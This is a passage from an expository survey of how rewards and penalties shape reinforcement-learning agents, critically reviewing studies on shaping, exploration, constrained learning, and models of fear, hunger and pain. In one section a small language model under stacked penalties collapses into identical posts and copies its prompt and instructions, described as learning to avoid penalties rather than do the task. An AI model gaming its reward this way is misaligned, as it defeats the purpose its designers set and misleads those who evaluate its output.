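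Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this cure. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. On a move from *s* to *s′*, the agent receives this extra reward:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that every best policy for the task with the extra rewards is also a best policy for the original task, and vice versa. To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path. Each state's potential comes in when the agent arrives and goes out again when it leaves, and the discounts match, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

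$$F_1+\gamma F_2+\gamma^2 F_3+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change where it started, so nothing it does affects this sum. The stored value of every action in state *s* falls by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. If episodes can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, because the potential of a state is subtracted only when the agent leaves it. Any extra reward that isn't based on a potential will change the best policy in some task, so a designer who uses one has to know something about the task at hand.

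A reward of −1 per step fits this form. Suppose γ = 0.9, the final state has a potential of 0, and every other state has a potential of 10. An ordinary step then adds 9 − 10 = −1, and the last step adds 0 − 10 = −10, the penalty that Müller and Kudenko's condition requires.

Many of the negative numbers in a shaped task are unrelated to mistakes. Suppose an agent moves from a state with a potential of 10 to a better one with a potential of 11. With γ = 0.9, its extra reward is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, a penalty for making progress. Müller and Kudenko show that continuous potentials always produce some rewards with the wrong sign, which can mislead an agent early in training, although the best policy stays the same. They also consider a potential equal to the best achievable value of each state. The best action then earns exactly 0 on average, and every worse action earns less.

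### Penalties that send an agent exploring

Adding a constant to every reward may leave the best policy unchanged and still change how quickly an agent finds it. Early in training, the effect of a reward depends on the initial values the programmer chose. Müller and Kudenko show that in Q-learning, if every stored value begins at *Q*₀, the first try of an action raises its value only when the reward exceeds (1 − γ)*Q*₀. With *Q*₀ = 10 and γ = 0.9, this boundary is 1, so a reward of 0.5 lowers the action's value. With *Q*₀ = 0, the boundary is 0. Initial values at or near zero are common, which may be one reason negative rewards look so much like punishment.

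Now suppose a delivery robot chooses each morning between three routes that bring rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Its stored value for each route starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and it always takes the route with the highest stored value. On the first morning it happens to take the worst route, whose value rises to 0.5. The other two values are still 0, so the robot takes the worst route every morning after that.

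If its designer subtracts 4 from every reward, the routes bring −3, −2 and −1. The robot's estimate for the worst route falls to −1.5 on the first morning, so the next day it tries another, whose estimate falls to −1. On the third morning it tries the best route, whose estimate falls to −0.5 and then approaches −1 without reaching it, so the robot keeps to that route from then on. The constant penalties made the robot try every route once, because each route it tried fell below the untried ones, whose estimates were still zero.

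Sun and colleagues show that subtracting a constant from the rewards is equivalent to keeping the rewards unchanged and starting with higher estimates, a well-known technique called *optimistic initial values*. With a discount of 0.9, a shift of −1 has the same effect as starting every estimate 10 higher. They tested this in a grid world where the only reward was +1 at the far corner, and Q-learning reached the goal faster with the shifted rewards than with a bonus for rarely visited states. They point out that an agent has to reach a new state before it can collect a novelty bonus, whereas an optimistic estimate makes it more likely to go there in the first place. Adding a positive constant makes an agent stick to what it has already tried. Sun and colleagues recommend this for agents that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot check their guesses.

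*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses the same shift to keep an agent from settling on a poor strategy. The agent adjusts the settings of an optimisation algorithm while the algorithm runs.

Too much optimism is expensive, because the agent has to try every action in every state, possibly several times. Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this on a grid of 25 by 25 squares with the ideal potential, where the best actions earn 0. Starting values of 1 and of −1 both failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. A start at 0 worked, and a start very close to 0 worked best. (They print that last value as 0.01, but their argument requires a number slightly below zero, so a minus sign has probably gone missing.)

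Sun and colleagues call this behaviour "curiosity-driven exploration", but no part of the agent measures novelty or uncertainty. The designer has only subtracted from the rewards, so that each action turns out worse than the agent expected. Someone watching the robot try one route after another could reasonably describe it either as curious or as fleeing repeated disappointment.

### Penalties that stop exploration

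The delivery robot explored because every action brought a penalty. A penalty on only some actions can discourage exploration. Suppose a robot can search a drawer or stand still. One search in twenty turns up a key worth +10, every other search gives a reward of −0.1, and standing still gives 0. The average reward for searching is about 0.4. But the first search will probably fail, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the robot's estimate of the value of searching then drops from 0 to −0.05. Its estimate for standing still remains 0, so if it always takes the higher-valued action, it never searches again. Like the rat that kept fleeing after the experimenter had switched off the shocks, it never finds out that its estimate is wrong.

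Without the penalty, a failed search would leave the two values tied at 0, and a robot that broke ties at random would eventually find the key. The same would happen if standing still were also penalised by 0.1.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports this kind of paralysis in much larger learning systems. In its MysteryPath environment, an invisible path crosses a grid from the start to a goal. The agent can see the goal and its own position but must find the path by stepping. A step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, after 128 steps at most, so an agent with a memory can retrace the safe squares and then test a new one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1. In one version of the task, each step off the path also gives a reward of −1/128,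 or about −0.008.

They trained five kinds of neural network that have a memory and one that has none, each from ten random seeds and for 20 million steps. They also repeated the training with two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD, which both pay the agent for observations that are new within the episode. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal:

| Network | No penalty | Penalty | No penalty, E3B | Penalty, E3B | No penalty, NovelD | Penalty, NovelD |
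|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With the penalty and no bonus, success fell to zero in all six. It was already low before the penalty, at 0.06 without a memory and 0.14 to 0.20 with one. With both the penalty and the bonus, by contrast, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet succeeded more than half the time.

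The penalised agents kept moving quite randomly until the 128 steps ran out, but only on squares they had found to be safe. Their falls dropped to zero. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that these agents never reached the goal in training, so they never received the +1 to learn from. With a bonus, agents first reached the goal within about 10,000 steps.

Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the penalty as avoidable and the optimum as unchanged, but that is exactly true only for an agent that already knows the path. Each episode has a new path, so even the best possible learner has to fall a few times to find it. The total penalty is still small. GatedDeltaNet with E3B fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.055, and reached the goal about 60% of the time. Exploring therefore gave a far higher return than wandering safely, which gave zero, so the agents that wandered had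 settled on a bad policy and were not rationally avoiding the penalty.

Both bonuses brought the networks with a memory back to roughly the level they reached with the same bonus and no penalty, although NovelD left GRU, LSTM and Mamba-2 about 0.05 short. Averaged over training, the E3B bonus was 2.6 times the size of the penalty per step, and the NovelD bonus was only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus does not have to outweigh the penalty to get an agent moving again. The averages don't quite establish this, because NovelD gives a bonus only when the agent meets something for the first time in an episode, and on those few steps the bonus may well have been larger than the penalty.

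Another version of the task suggests that the minus sign mattered less than it seems. Here the agents received no penalties, but they got a reward of 1/1280, a tenth the size of the earlier penalty, each time they stepped back onto a square they already knew. Collecting this reward forever would have been worth much less than one visit to the goal. Success without a bonus still fell to between 0.01 and 0.07, nearly as low as with the penalty, because both versions made familiar squares slightly more attractive than unknown ones.

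The penalty caused no such collapse in a second environment, MemoryS13, where the agent sees an object near its starting point, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at a fork. A guess is right half the time. The penalty was 1/845 per move. GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored about 0.50 with or without it. GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, both within the spread between seeds.

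Malegaonkar and colleagues' explanation is that an agent in this environment has no way to avoid the penalty, but their appendix lists a "done" action that carries no penalty and can be repeated indefinitely. A more plausible explanation is that an agent earns +1 half the time by walking to the fork and guessing, so it soon gets evidence that moving can lead to reward. An agent on the invisible path almost never gets that evidence. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by making the reward in MemoryS13 harder to find. All of these results come from one learning algorithm in small grid worlds, so they show that a small penalty can halt learning, but not how often it does so elsewhere.

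### Stacked penalties in a language model

Something similar may have happened to a language model. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. A post received a higher reward if it resembled successful posts written by people, and typical rewards ran from 0.1 to 0.8. The model wrote eight posts for each article, and the algorithm favoured those that scored above the group's average.

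In an early run of 347 steps, the posts were varied for about the first 80 steps, with rewards between 0.21 and 0.48 in a sample group. By step 100 the posts were much alike, and after that all eight were identical, each consisting of the article's title followed by its link. Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for posts that resembled each other, then another for posts that repeated themselves. Under the combined penalties, the model began to copy its prompt, and later the standing instructions given before every task. They concluded that it had learned to avoid penalties instead of writing well, and cut the penalties by 60 to 75%.

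Krishnan and Evans's figures are inconsistent. The listed penalties are 0.2 to 0.3 for echoing the prompt, 0.1 for similar posts, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for certain patterns and 0.2 for an empty post, which add up to between 0.85 and 1.0. They give 0.85 as the most that the original, harmful penalties could reach, but a few lines later they say that they reduced the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. The listed figures are probably the reduced ones, because a fall from 2.8 to 0.85 matches the 70% cut they describe, and they list nearly the same penalties elsewhere as part of the finished system. If so, even the reduced penalties can exceed their own limit for stacked penalties, which is half of the typical reward, or 0.4 at the very most.

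Their explanation that the penalties overwhelmed the positive rewards also needs a correction, because it suggests that the problem was totals below zero. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score, so a penalty that all eight posts share cancels out. Penalties affect learning only when they differ within a group. Suppose an original post earns 0.48 and triggers two penalties of 0.2, while a dull one earns 0.35 and triggers none. The scores are 0.08 and 0.35, so the model learns to write dull posts. Adding 1 to both scores would make them clearly positive without changing what the model learns.

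The subtraction also explains why the model got stuck. Eight identical posts all get the same score, which is also their average, so the reward doesn't push the model to change in any direction. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model sought out this condition because it was safe. The lack of pressure can explain why the model stayed there, but not how it got there. They ran no comparison in which only the penalties changed, so their account is a plausible anecdote and much weaker evidence than the grid-world experiment.

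### The case for an explicit penalty

Designers can still have good reason to use penalties. *Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Pula, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) argues that withholding a reward is too weak a deterrent where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a self-driving car that earns +10 for reaching its destination and +5 for stopping at a red light. If running the light earns 0, the car may still do it to take a shortcut, so the paper proposes a penalty of −20.

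At a single junction, the penalty only widens the difference in reward between stopping and not stopping from 5 to 25, and a reward of 25 for stopping would do the same. Over a whole journey, however, a car that earns 25 at every red light should look for red lights, much as the bicycle went round in circles. Even at 5 each, three red lights are worth more than the destination. A car can't gain reward by seeking out a penalty. Penalising a rare and clearly bad event also leaves the rest of the car's driving unchanged, provided that the car can avoid the event without giving up the trip. This seems a better reason for penalties than the one Pula and colleagues give, and it doesn't require zero to mean anything.

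Their experiments don't settle the matter. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they report success rates about 4% higher than those of existing methods, but they added both penalties and a scheme for learning from both ends of a task at once, so either could have produced the gain. One penalty was for straying from a known best path and the other was for leaving some possible moves unused, so neither was for dangerous acts. In their worked example, an agent crosses a small grid and incurs a penalty of 5.1, of which 3 is for never moving up or left, even though the ideal path runs diagonally and never moves in those directions either.

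The car could also fail like the agents on the invisible path. If it runs three red lights on an early trip and still arrives, its total is 10 − 60 = −50, whereas a car that stays parked gets 0. A designer could subtract points for time spent parked, or first let the car practise on roads without traffic lights, so that it receives the +10 several times before its first penalty.

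## Designs that borrow more: separate punishment, fear, mood and hunger

A designer who subtracts points while a self-driving car stands parked does not care about parking for its own sake. The penalty is there to help the car learn to arrive. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a general method on this gap between the number an agent learns from and the result its designer wants. They call the result *fitness*, because for an animal evolution takes the designer's place. Given a learning agent, a range of environments and a measure of fitness, the *optimal reward function* is the one whose learners end up fittest on average:

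$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

Here *h*ᵣ is the history of an agent that learns from reward *r* over its lifetime in a randomly drawn environment, and *F* scores that history.

In their first experiment, food lies in one corner of a small grid and water in another. Each meal adds 1 to an agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

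| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | +1.0 | +0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst does not affect its fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agents ate too little.

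In a second experiment, the food was in boxes that the agent had to open, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent by 0.01 when a box was half open and by 0.05 otherwise. Agents that learned from it practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, so they were ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity, although their search only chose reward values.

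An agent with unlimited time should not need this help. Q-learning would eventually learn that water leads to food even if only eating were rewarded. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards help agents whose computing power is limited, as it is for all practical agents. Whether a term for thirst or fear is worth adding therefore depends on the learner as well as the task.

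### Separate values for reward and punishment

The best reward function in the thirst experiment still combined everything into one number per step. In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) proposed MaxPain, an algorithm that keeps rewards and punishments separate, based on evidence that brains do something similar. They also raise the possibility that brains have a second system partly because neurons have trouble representing negative quantities. Computers don't have this problem, so separating rewards and punishments in an algorithm needs another justification.

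MaxPain first splits each reward *r* into a positive part *r*⁺ and a negative part *r*⁻, one of which is always zero. A burn of −10 becomes 0 and −10. The agent then learns two values for each action, and moves them towards these targets:

$$Q^{+}:\; r^{+}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{+}(s',a')\qquad\qquad Q^{-}:\; r^{-}+\gamma\min_{a'}Q^{-}(s',a')$$

The first target assumes that the agent will do as well as possible from the next state onwards, and the second that it will do as badly as possible. To choose an action, the agent adds the two values, with weight *w* on the first and 1 − *w* on the second.

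Using the minimum passes negative values further back to earlier actions than ordinary Q-learning does. Under ordinary Q-learning, the value of entering the maze stayed at 0 even when the rat kept getting shocked behind the third door, because it could still turn right at the junction. With the minimum, the value of entering would also fall towards −1.

Suppose a kitchen robot can reach a cup worth +10 by a short route of two moves or a long route of three. Halfway along the short route it passes a hot plate, and touching the plate brings −10. Reaching the cup or touching the plate ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The short route has a positive value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the long route has one of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. After one move along the short route, the robot could touch the plate on its next move, which gives a negative value of −9. After one move along the long route, it would have to turn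 back first, so the worst case is touching the plate three moves later, which gives −7.29.

| Weight *w* on reward | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.00 | 8.10 | Short |
| 0.7 | 3.60 | 3.48 | Short |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | Long |

Ordinary Q-learning also settles on the short route, because a robot that always takes the best action never touches the plate. But that route is risky for a robot that still makes random moves to explore. Elfwing and Seymour report that MaxPain made early learning much safer in a grid world and in a task where a car has to climb out of a valley.

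SARSA, an older algorithm, offers a less drastic remedy for this particular fault. It builds its target from the action the agent actually takes next, so the agent's random slips already lower the value of a risky route. MaxPain is much more pessimistic, because it assumes that a robot on the long route would turn back and burn itself, which a reasonable policy would not do. The designer controls this pessimism through *w*, and the choice of route here depends entirely on that setting.

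Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, softened the assumption. They replaced the maximum and minimum with one formula that has an adjustable parameter η:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}e^{\eta Q(s,a)}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of actions. For two actions worth 0 and −10, a very large η gives 0, the best case. Values of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for η give −3.8, −5 and −6.2, and a very large negative η gives −10. In their grid worlds, the agents spread penalties effectively across the states only when η was negative.

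An agent that avoids pain collects few painful experiences, so it has little data for learning its punishment values. Wang and Uchibe therefore store experiences in two memories. They put an experience in the punishment memory if a pain-seeking policy would have been likely to make the same move.

### Coupling the two policies

In these designs the reward values and the punishment values develop separately and meet only when the agent acts. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let each affect what the other learns. The reward-seeking policy π⁺ starts from the preferences of the pain-avoiding policy, written ¬π⁻, and adjusts them by the reward values:

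$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\neg\pi^{-}(a\mid s)\;e^{\eta Q^{+}(s,a)}$$

The rule follows from a penalty on the distance between the two policies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the formula that gave the information gain from a coin toss. A larger η weakens the link between the policies. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy would take the short route to the cup with a probability of 0.2. The reward values of 9 and 8.1 raise this probability to 0.38 when η is 1, and to more than 0.999 when η is 10.

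Wang and Uchibe tested the coupled design on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in three mazes. Reaching the goal brought +5 and each collision −0.5. They compared it with three other methods and averaged the results over five runs:

| Method | Separate punishment values | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | No | Longest paths and most collisions |
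| Soft Q-learning | No | Far fewer collisions, but long paths |
| Uncoupled version of 2024 | Yes | Efficient paths, but a variable collision rate in the hardest maze |
| Coupled version of 2026 | Yes | Comparable paths, steadier collision rate, slightly slower start |

They attribute the steadier collision rate to knowledge of danger now shaping the reward values directly, but their settings allow it little influence. To stop a half-trained policy from misleading its partner, they blend each policy with a uniform distribution, and the blend that worked best was 60% uniform. If the robot had five actions, each would then have a probability between 0.12 and 0.52, so the pain-avoiding policy could make one action at most 4.3 times as likely as another. They also set η to 1,000, which means a difference of 0.0015 between two reward values is enough to cancel even that largest ratio, in a task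 whose goal is worth 5.

Wang and Uchibe's equations therefore imply that the coupling can do little more than break ties in these mazes. That might help early in training, when the robot knows nothing about the goal and most actions are tied. But five runs are little evidence of which method is steadier, and Wang and Uchibe tuned η and the blend for this study while taking the other methods' settings from earlier work. The comparison supports treating collisions separately more than it supports the coupling, but even that support is limited, because soft Q-learning made the robot much safer without any separation.

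### A limit in place of a price

A penalty puts a price on harm, and an agent will accept the harm for a large enough gain. MaxPain changes how the agent estimates the price without removing the trade. *Constrained reinforcement learning* sets a limit instead. The designer leaves harm out of the reward, counts it as a separate cost *c*, and asks for the highest reward that keeps the expected cost at or below a number *d*:

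$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route that earns 10 and ends in a collision on 20% of trips, and a slow route that earns 6 and ends in a collision on 1%. With a penalty of 30 per collision, the fast route is worth 4 on average and the slow route 5.7, so the robot takes the slow route. If the company later doubles the reward for deliveries, the averages become 14 and 11.7, and the robot switches to the fast route even though nobody decided that collisions matter less. A limit of five collisions per hundred trips would have stayed in force after the change.

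However, the limit applies to the average collision rate, so the robot can collide as often as the limit allows. It does best by taking the fast route on about 21% of trips, which brings its collision rate to exactly 5%. A designer who considers every collision unacceptable has to set the limit at zero, and may then find that no route meets it.

In practice, many algorithms enforce a limit by adjusting a penalty, raising it while the robot's collisions exceed the limit and lowering it while they stay below. The designer then has to choose a tolerable amount of harm, which is usually easier than guessing the right penalty. Wang and Uchibe draw a different contrast, in which constrained methods concentrate on preventing failures while reward–punishment methods learn from them. This difference is smaller for a robot that starts with no knowledge, since it has to cause some collisions to learn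 which actions lead to them.

*ROSARL* (2023) keeps a single reward and has the agent calculate how large the penalty should be. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far, and the penalty for an unsafe state is at least the gap between them. With this method, the agent that preferred a pit worth −3 to a long walk worth −5 would have avoided the pit. If its estimates had ranged from −5 at the start to +4 one step from the goal, the pit would have brought −9, making the walk the better choice.

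### Emotions as prediction errors

Other researchers look for emotions in quantities that an ordinary agent already calculates. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) treats joy as a positive reward prediction error and distress as a negative one. In this theory, hope and fear are the same errors arising from imagined events, so they require a model of what might happen next. Relief and disappointment follow when the real outcome corrects the fear or hope.

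Broekens illustrates this with his own family. His six-year-old son climbs rocks without fear, but his wife is afraid when she holds the boy firmly at the edge of a ravine, even though the climbing is more dangerous. She imagines him falling, and the imagined drop in value registers as a real error. The boy does not look ahead, so he experiences no such error.

Broekens treats pain as a fixed bodily signal that feeds into the reward, rather than as an emotion, which depends on how the reward compares with expectation. The earlier numerical examples show that pain and distress can occur separately. A burn of −10 produced an error of −9.3, which is pain with distress. A robot that expected 5 and received 1 had an error of −4, which is distress without pain. A burn of only −0.5 produced an error of +0.2, which would be pain with joy. "Pain as negative reward" and "distress as negative prediction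 error" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The theory also implies that emotions fade with learning. Once an agent has fully absorbed a danger into its values, imagining the danger no longer produces an error, and fear should disappear. This fits an experienced climber well, but not people who remain afraid of something they have known for years. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues, including Broekens, allow for emotions that depend on the values themselves and so can outlast learning. A robot with such emotions would register fear beside a drop as long as it stayed there. The two accounts differ on well-trained agents, and experiments with people who face a familiar danger could help decide between them.

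Some of the theory's success comes from how Broekens defines emotions. He defines them as positive or negative reactions to events that give feedback for future action, which comes close to describing the prediction error. This definition excludes surprise, startle and rage, although many psychologists count surprise among the basic emotions. It also excludes mood, because mood lasts longer than a reaction to an event.

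For an engineer, the theory only describes an agent, because Q-learning already calculates the error and calling it distress does not change the robot's behaviour. Broekens accepts that the same applies to people. He thinks his wife's fear does not make her hold on to her son, because the same change in value causes both the fear and the grip.

### Fear as a separate predictor

Zachary Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, proposed a fear mechanism that does change behaviour. They started from a weakness of agents that store their values in a neural network. When such an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its recent experience no longer contains any, and further training can overwrite what it knew. The agent then repeats the catastrophe and has to learn the lesson again. (Maass's simulated floor layers had similar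 trouble when they forgot each day's pain overnight.)

Their remedy is a second network that learns to distinguish states shortly before past catastrophes from safe ones. For each new state *s′* it gives a probability *F*(*s′*) that a catastrophe is near, and the agent's learning target becomes

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

With λ = 5 and *F*(*s′*) = 0.8, the agent loses 4 units of reward before anything has gone wrong. The analogy with fear is useful because it suggests two functions that a plain penalty lacks, an early warning and a memory that does not depend on recent experience. But the extra penalty is not derived from a potential function, so it can change the optimal policy. A robot may then avoid a safe path because it runs close to a drop, as a fearful person might.

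### Hunger as distance from a set point

Fear lowers the value of certain places, whereas hunger changes what the same object is worth from one hour to the next. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) gave this idea its standard form in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*. *Homeostasis* is the body's tendency to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a healthy level. If *h*ᵢ is the current level of one such quantity and *h*ᵢ* its ideal level, the agent's *drive* is its overall distance from the ideal, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

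$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_i\left|h_i^{*}-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}\Big)^{1/m}\qquad\qquad r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows. Suppose that energy is the only quantity, its ideal level is 10, and *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, which makes the drive equal to the squared distance. One meal adds 3 units of energy:

| Agent | Energy before and after | Drive before and after | Reward for the meal |
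|---|---|---|---|
| Starved | 2 → 5 | 64 → 25 | +39 |
| Hungry | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | +9 |
| Fed | 9 → 12 | 1 → 4 | −3 |

A designer might worry that an agent would starve itself in order to enjoy its meals more. The formula prevents this in the same way that a correct shaping reward kept an agent from stepping back and forth for profit. Letting its energy fall from 10 to 2 costs the agent 64, and eating its way back returns 64. With a discount γ below 1 the gain comes later and counts for less, so the agent loses by the detour. Adding up the rewards shows this in general:

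$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t=D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}D(H_{t+1})$$

The agent cannot change its initial drive *D*(*H*₀), so it can increase the total only by keeping its later drives small. Seeking reward and staying healthy therefore become the same task, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main theoretical result. This is also a practical advantage over the thirst experiment, where Singh and colleagues had to search thousands of reward functions for a good balance between food and water. The designer of a homeostatic agent still chooses the ideal levels and the exponents, but each has a clear meaning.

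An agent at its ideal level has nothing left to gain, and any effort would use energy, so if food is always at hand, it should eat when it needs to and otherwise keep still. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, cite experiments in which rats left a home cage with free food to explore a maze. They conclude that hunger and thirst are temporary means to a more basic aim of keeping a wide variety of actions and states open. On this view, starvation is bad because a dead animal, like a robot with an empty battery, has no choice of actions left. The experiments are good evidence that reducing hunger is not an animal's only motive, but they do not show that a single aim lies behind all the others, since a reward with separate terms for hunger and curiosity would also send a fed rat into the maze.

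### Happiness and a belief in pain

Hunger makes a reward depend on the state of the body. Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan (2022), in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, made it depend on what the agent is used to and what it aspires to. Their reward has three weighted terms:

$$f^{h}=w_1 O+w_2 E+w_3 C$$

*O* ("Objective") is the ordinary reward for the task. *E* ("Expect") measures the outcome against what the agent expected, so a repeated reward counts for less, as when people get used to a higher income. *C* ("Compare") subtracts a fixed aspiration level ρ from the reward. With ρ = 0.7, a reward of 1 counts as 0.3 and no reward as −0.7. Dubey and colleagues found that agents with these extra terms had lower happiness scores under their own formula but learned faster, and they attributed this to the comparison encouraging exploration. Subtracting a constant also encouraged exploration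 in the delivery robot that tried all three of its routes.

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, added pain to this formula:

$$f^{w}=f^{h}-w_4\cdot\Pr(\text{pain}\mid\text{observations so far})$$

Their agent uses its own happiness to infer whether it is in pain, rather than receiving pain from the environment. At each step it observes "noxious" if *f*ʰ is below zero and "harmless" otherwise, then updates its belief with a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for estimating an unobserved state. In the "normal" version, a noxious observation has a probability of 0.8 during pain and 0.1 without it. In the "chronic" version, pain usually persists, and a noxious observation has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain.

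The agents lived in a grid of 7 by 7 squares and earned +1 for every step they spent on a food square. The food either stayed in one place for 2,500 steps or moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps in a life of 5,000. For each combination of terms, Petrowski and Gašić searched for the best weights and learning settings. These are the average numbers of steps on the food for the best agents, over 300 simulated lives:

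| Terms in the happiness formula | Fixed food: no pain | Normal | Chronic | Moving food: no pain | Normal | Chronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1,859 | 2,280 | 2,266 | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expect | 1,973 | 2,296 | 2,295 | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
| Compare | 2,272 | 2,269 | 2,270 | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| Objective and Expect | 1,973 | 2,296 | 2,295 | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
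| Objective and Compare | 2,272 | 2,269 | 2,270 | 4,009 | 4,166 | 4,205 |
| Expect and Compare | 2,291 | 2,311 | 2,300 | 4,194 | 4,223 | 4,235 |
| All three | 2,291 | 2,311 | 2,301 | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

Pain brings large gains in the rows without a comparison term. With "Compare" alone it brings no significant gain in either environment, and when the food does not move it does not help "Objective and Compare" either. In the last two rows the gains are about 1% or less, and normal pain does not significantly improve the full formula when the food moves. Petrowski and Gašić conclude that an agent learns better when it models its own aversive state. They add that the chronic-pain agent resembles an addict, because its well-being is below zero except on the food, where it only reaches zero.

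### Pain or a constant?

The chronic agent's belief in pain stays at about 0.78 for life. A noxious observation is equally likely with and without pain, so no observation carries information about whether the agent is in pain. Petrowski and Gašić acknowledge that this model approximates a constant deduction. But the normal agent in the "Objective" row has a constant deduction too. Its happiness is a positive weight times a reward of 0 or 1, which is never below zero, so it never observes anything noxious, and its belief in pain settles at 0.05 within a few steps.

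With the weights that won the search, these are the rewards that four of the agents received when the food moved:

| Agent | Ordinary step | Step on the food | Steps on the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, no pain | 0 | +0.10 | 1,587 |
| Objective, normal pain | −0.05 | +0.05 | 3,102 |
| Objective, chronic pain | −0.70 | 0 | 4,143 |
| Compare, no pain | −0.10 | 0 | 4,171 |

The last two agents have the same reward function, apart from a factor of seven that does not affect which action is best. They also have the same learning rate and rate of random moves. One is described as having chronic pain and the other as having none. Their scores differ by 29, which is small compared with the standard deviation of almost 180 in each group.

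A constant deduction encouraged the delivery robot to explore, and it may also help an agent give up on food that has gone. For the normal-pain agent, staying on the food square forever is worth about 4.6, and after the food moves, that value takes about 70 updates to fall to zero. For the chronic-pain agent, staying was never worth more than zero, so it has much less to unlearn. The normal-pain agent might have done as well with a larger deduction, but its winning weights were already the smallest the search allowed for the reward and the largest it allowed for pain.

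The resemblance to addiction has the same origin. If a designer subtracts the value of the food from every reward, any agent will have negative well-being that rises to zero at the food. The agent in the bottom row shows this pattern without any model of pain.

The belief does vary for agents whose happiness includes expectations or comparisons, so pain could contribute something there. The normal model has hardly any memory, although Petrowski and Gašić describe it as smoothing the happiness signal. One noxious observation raises a calm agent's belief from 0.05 to 0.67, and one harmless observation brings it back to 0.08. In effect, the model adds a penalty whenever the agent's happiness is negative. For agents with both expectations and comparisons, this raised the score from 2,291 to 2,311 when the food stayed put, and from 4,194 to 4,223 when it moved. Gains of that size could also come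 from the search, since the pain agents had an additional weight to tune, which gave them many more chances to produce a high score. If each winner's reported average comes from the same 300 lives used to select it, the winners' scores will be slightly too high, and more so where there were more candidates.

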